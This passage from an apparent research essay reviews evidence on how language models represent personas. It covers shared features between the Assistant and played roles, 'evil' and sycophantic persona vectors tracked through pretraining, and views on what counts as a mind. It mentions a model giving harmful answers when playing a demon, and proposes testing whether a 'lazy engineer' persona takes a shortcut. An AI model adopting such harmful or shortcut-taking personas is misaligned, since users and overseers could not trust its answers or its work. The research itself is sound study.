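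Two characters may also be less separate inside a model than a prompt suggests. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the features active in a small Gemma chat model when it answered as the Assistant, played one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and wrote a story. At three depths in the network, the Assistant and the personas shared 30, 44 and 24 of the features studied, while the Assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. When the model had already spoken as a persona, strengthening certain features made it step out of the role and describe how it would play the part.

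This evidence suggests that when a model plays a dog, the Assistant is playing the role, while a dog in a story is a separate character. The main findings also held in a small Llama model. If large reasoning models work the same way, a model's "scrupulous engineer" and "lazy engineer" would share much of their machinery even before reinforcement learning, which then wouldn't be needed to explain why they reason alike. Prompting would also be a weak way to look for separate agents, because the Assistant would be playing both engineers.

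### From a direction to a character

A persona vector measures one trait, and characters with opposite aims can have the same score. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant on their axis, but a model gives harmful answers more often when it plays the demon. One label can also cover different characters, so a developer who saw only an "evil" score would not know which kind of evil it stood for. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined the text from which they computed their "evil" vector at successive stages of pretraining. Cruelty for its own sake became more common in that text early on, while harm done for the sake of an ideal stayed rare.

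A perspective that lasts for two sentences of a trace has an even weaker claim to be a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews what philosophers have required of anything in a language model that might count as one, including that it persist through a conversation and have coherent apparent beliefs and desires. Gemini's sceptical checker in the chemistry trace might have consistent views about chemistry, but nothing shows that it wants anything beyond a correct structure, or that the same checker would return on the next problem.

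Beckmann and Butlin consider the model as it runs in a single conversation one of the most serious candidates for a mind, because the network carries a large amount of internal information from each token to the next. On that view, all five perspectives in the chemistry trace belong to one candidate mind arguing with itself. But Beckmann and Butlin also defend two views that identify the mind with a persona, so the question isn't settled.

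The largest gap in the evidence is about training, because most of these studies examine a finished model or compare it with its base. Kim and colleagues followed a 3-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on one kind of puzzle, but they tracked its text rather than its activations.

The closest evidence comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who computed vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in Olmo 3's pretraining and used them to steer the model after each later training stage. The vectors became usable within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final versions, but they still worked on the finished model. Preference tuning weakened the traits most, and the reinforcement learning that followed weakened them only slightly further. Results were broadly similar for Apertus,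 an 8-billion-parameter model, except that most early "evil" vectors had almost no effect on its finished version.

If reinforcement learning were removing personas, that last stage should have had a larger effect, but a result from the Instruct version can't settle the question for models that write long traces. A fuller test would compare the two engineers in the Think and RL-Zero models at successive checkpoints, recording whether each engineer takes the shortcut and scoring their traces for a trait such as honesty.
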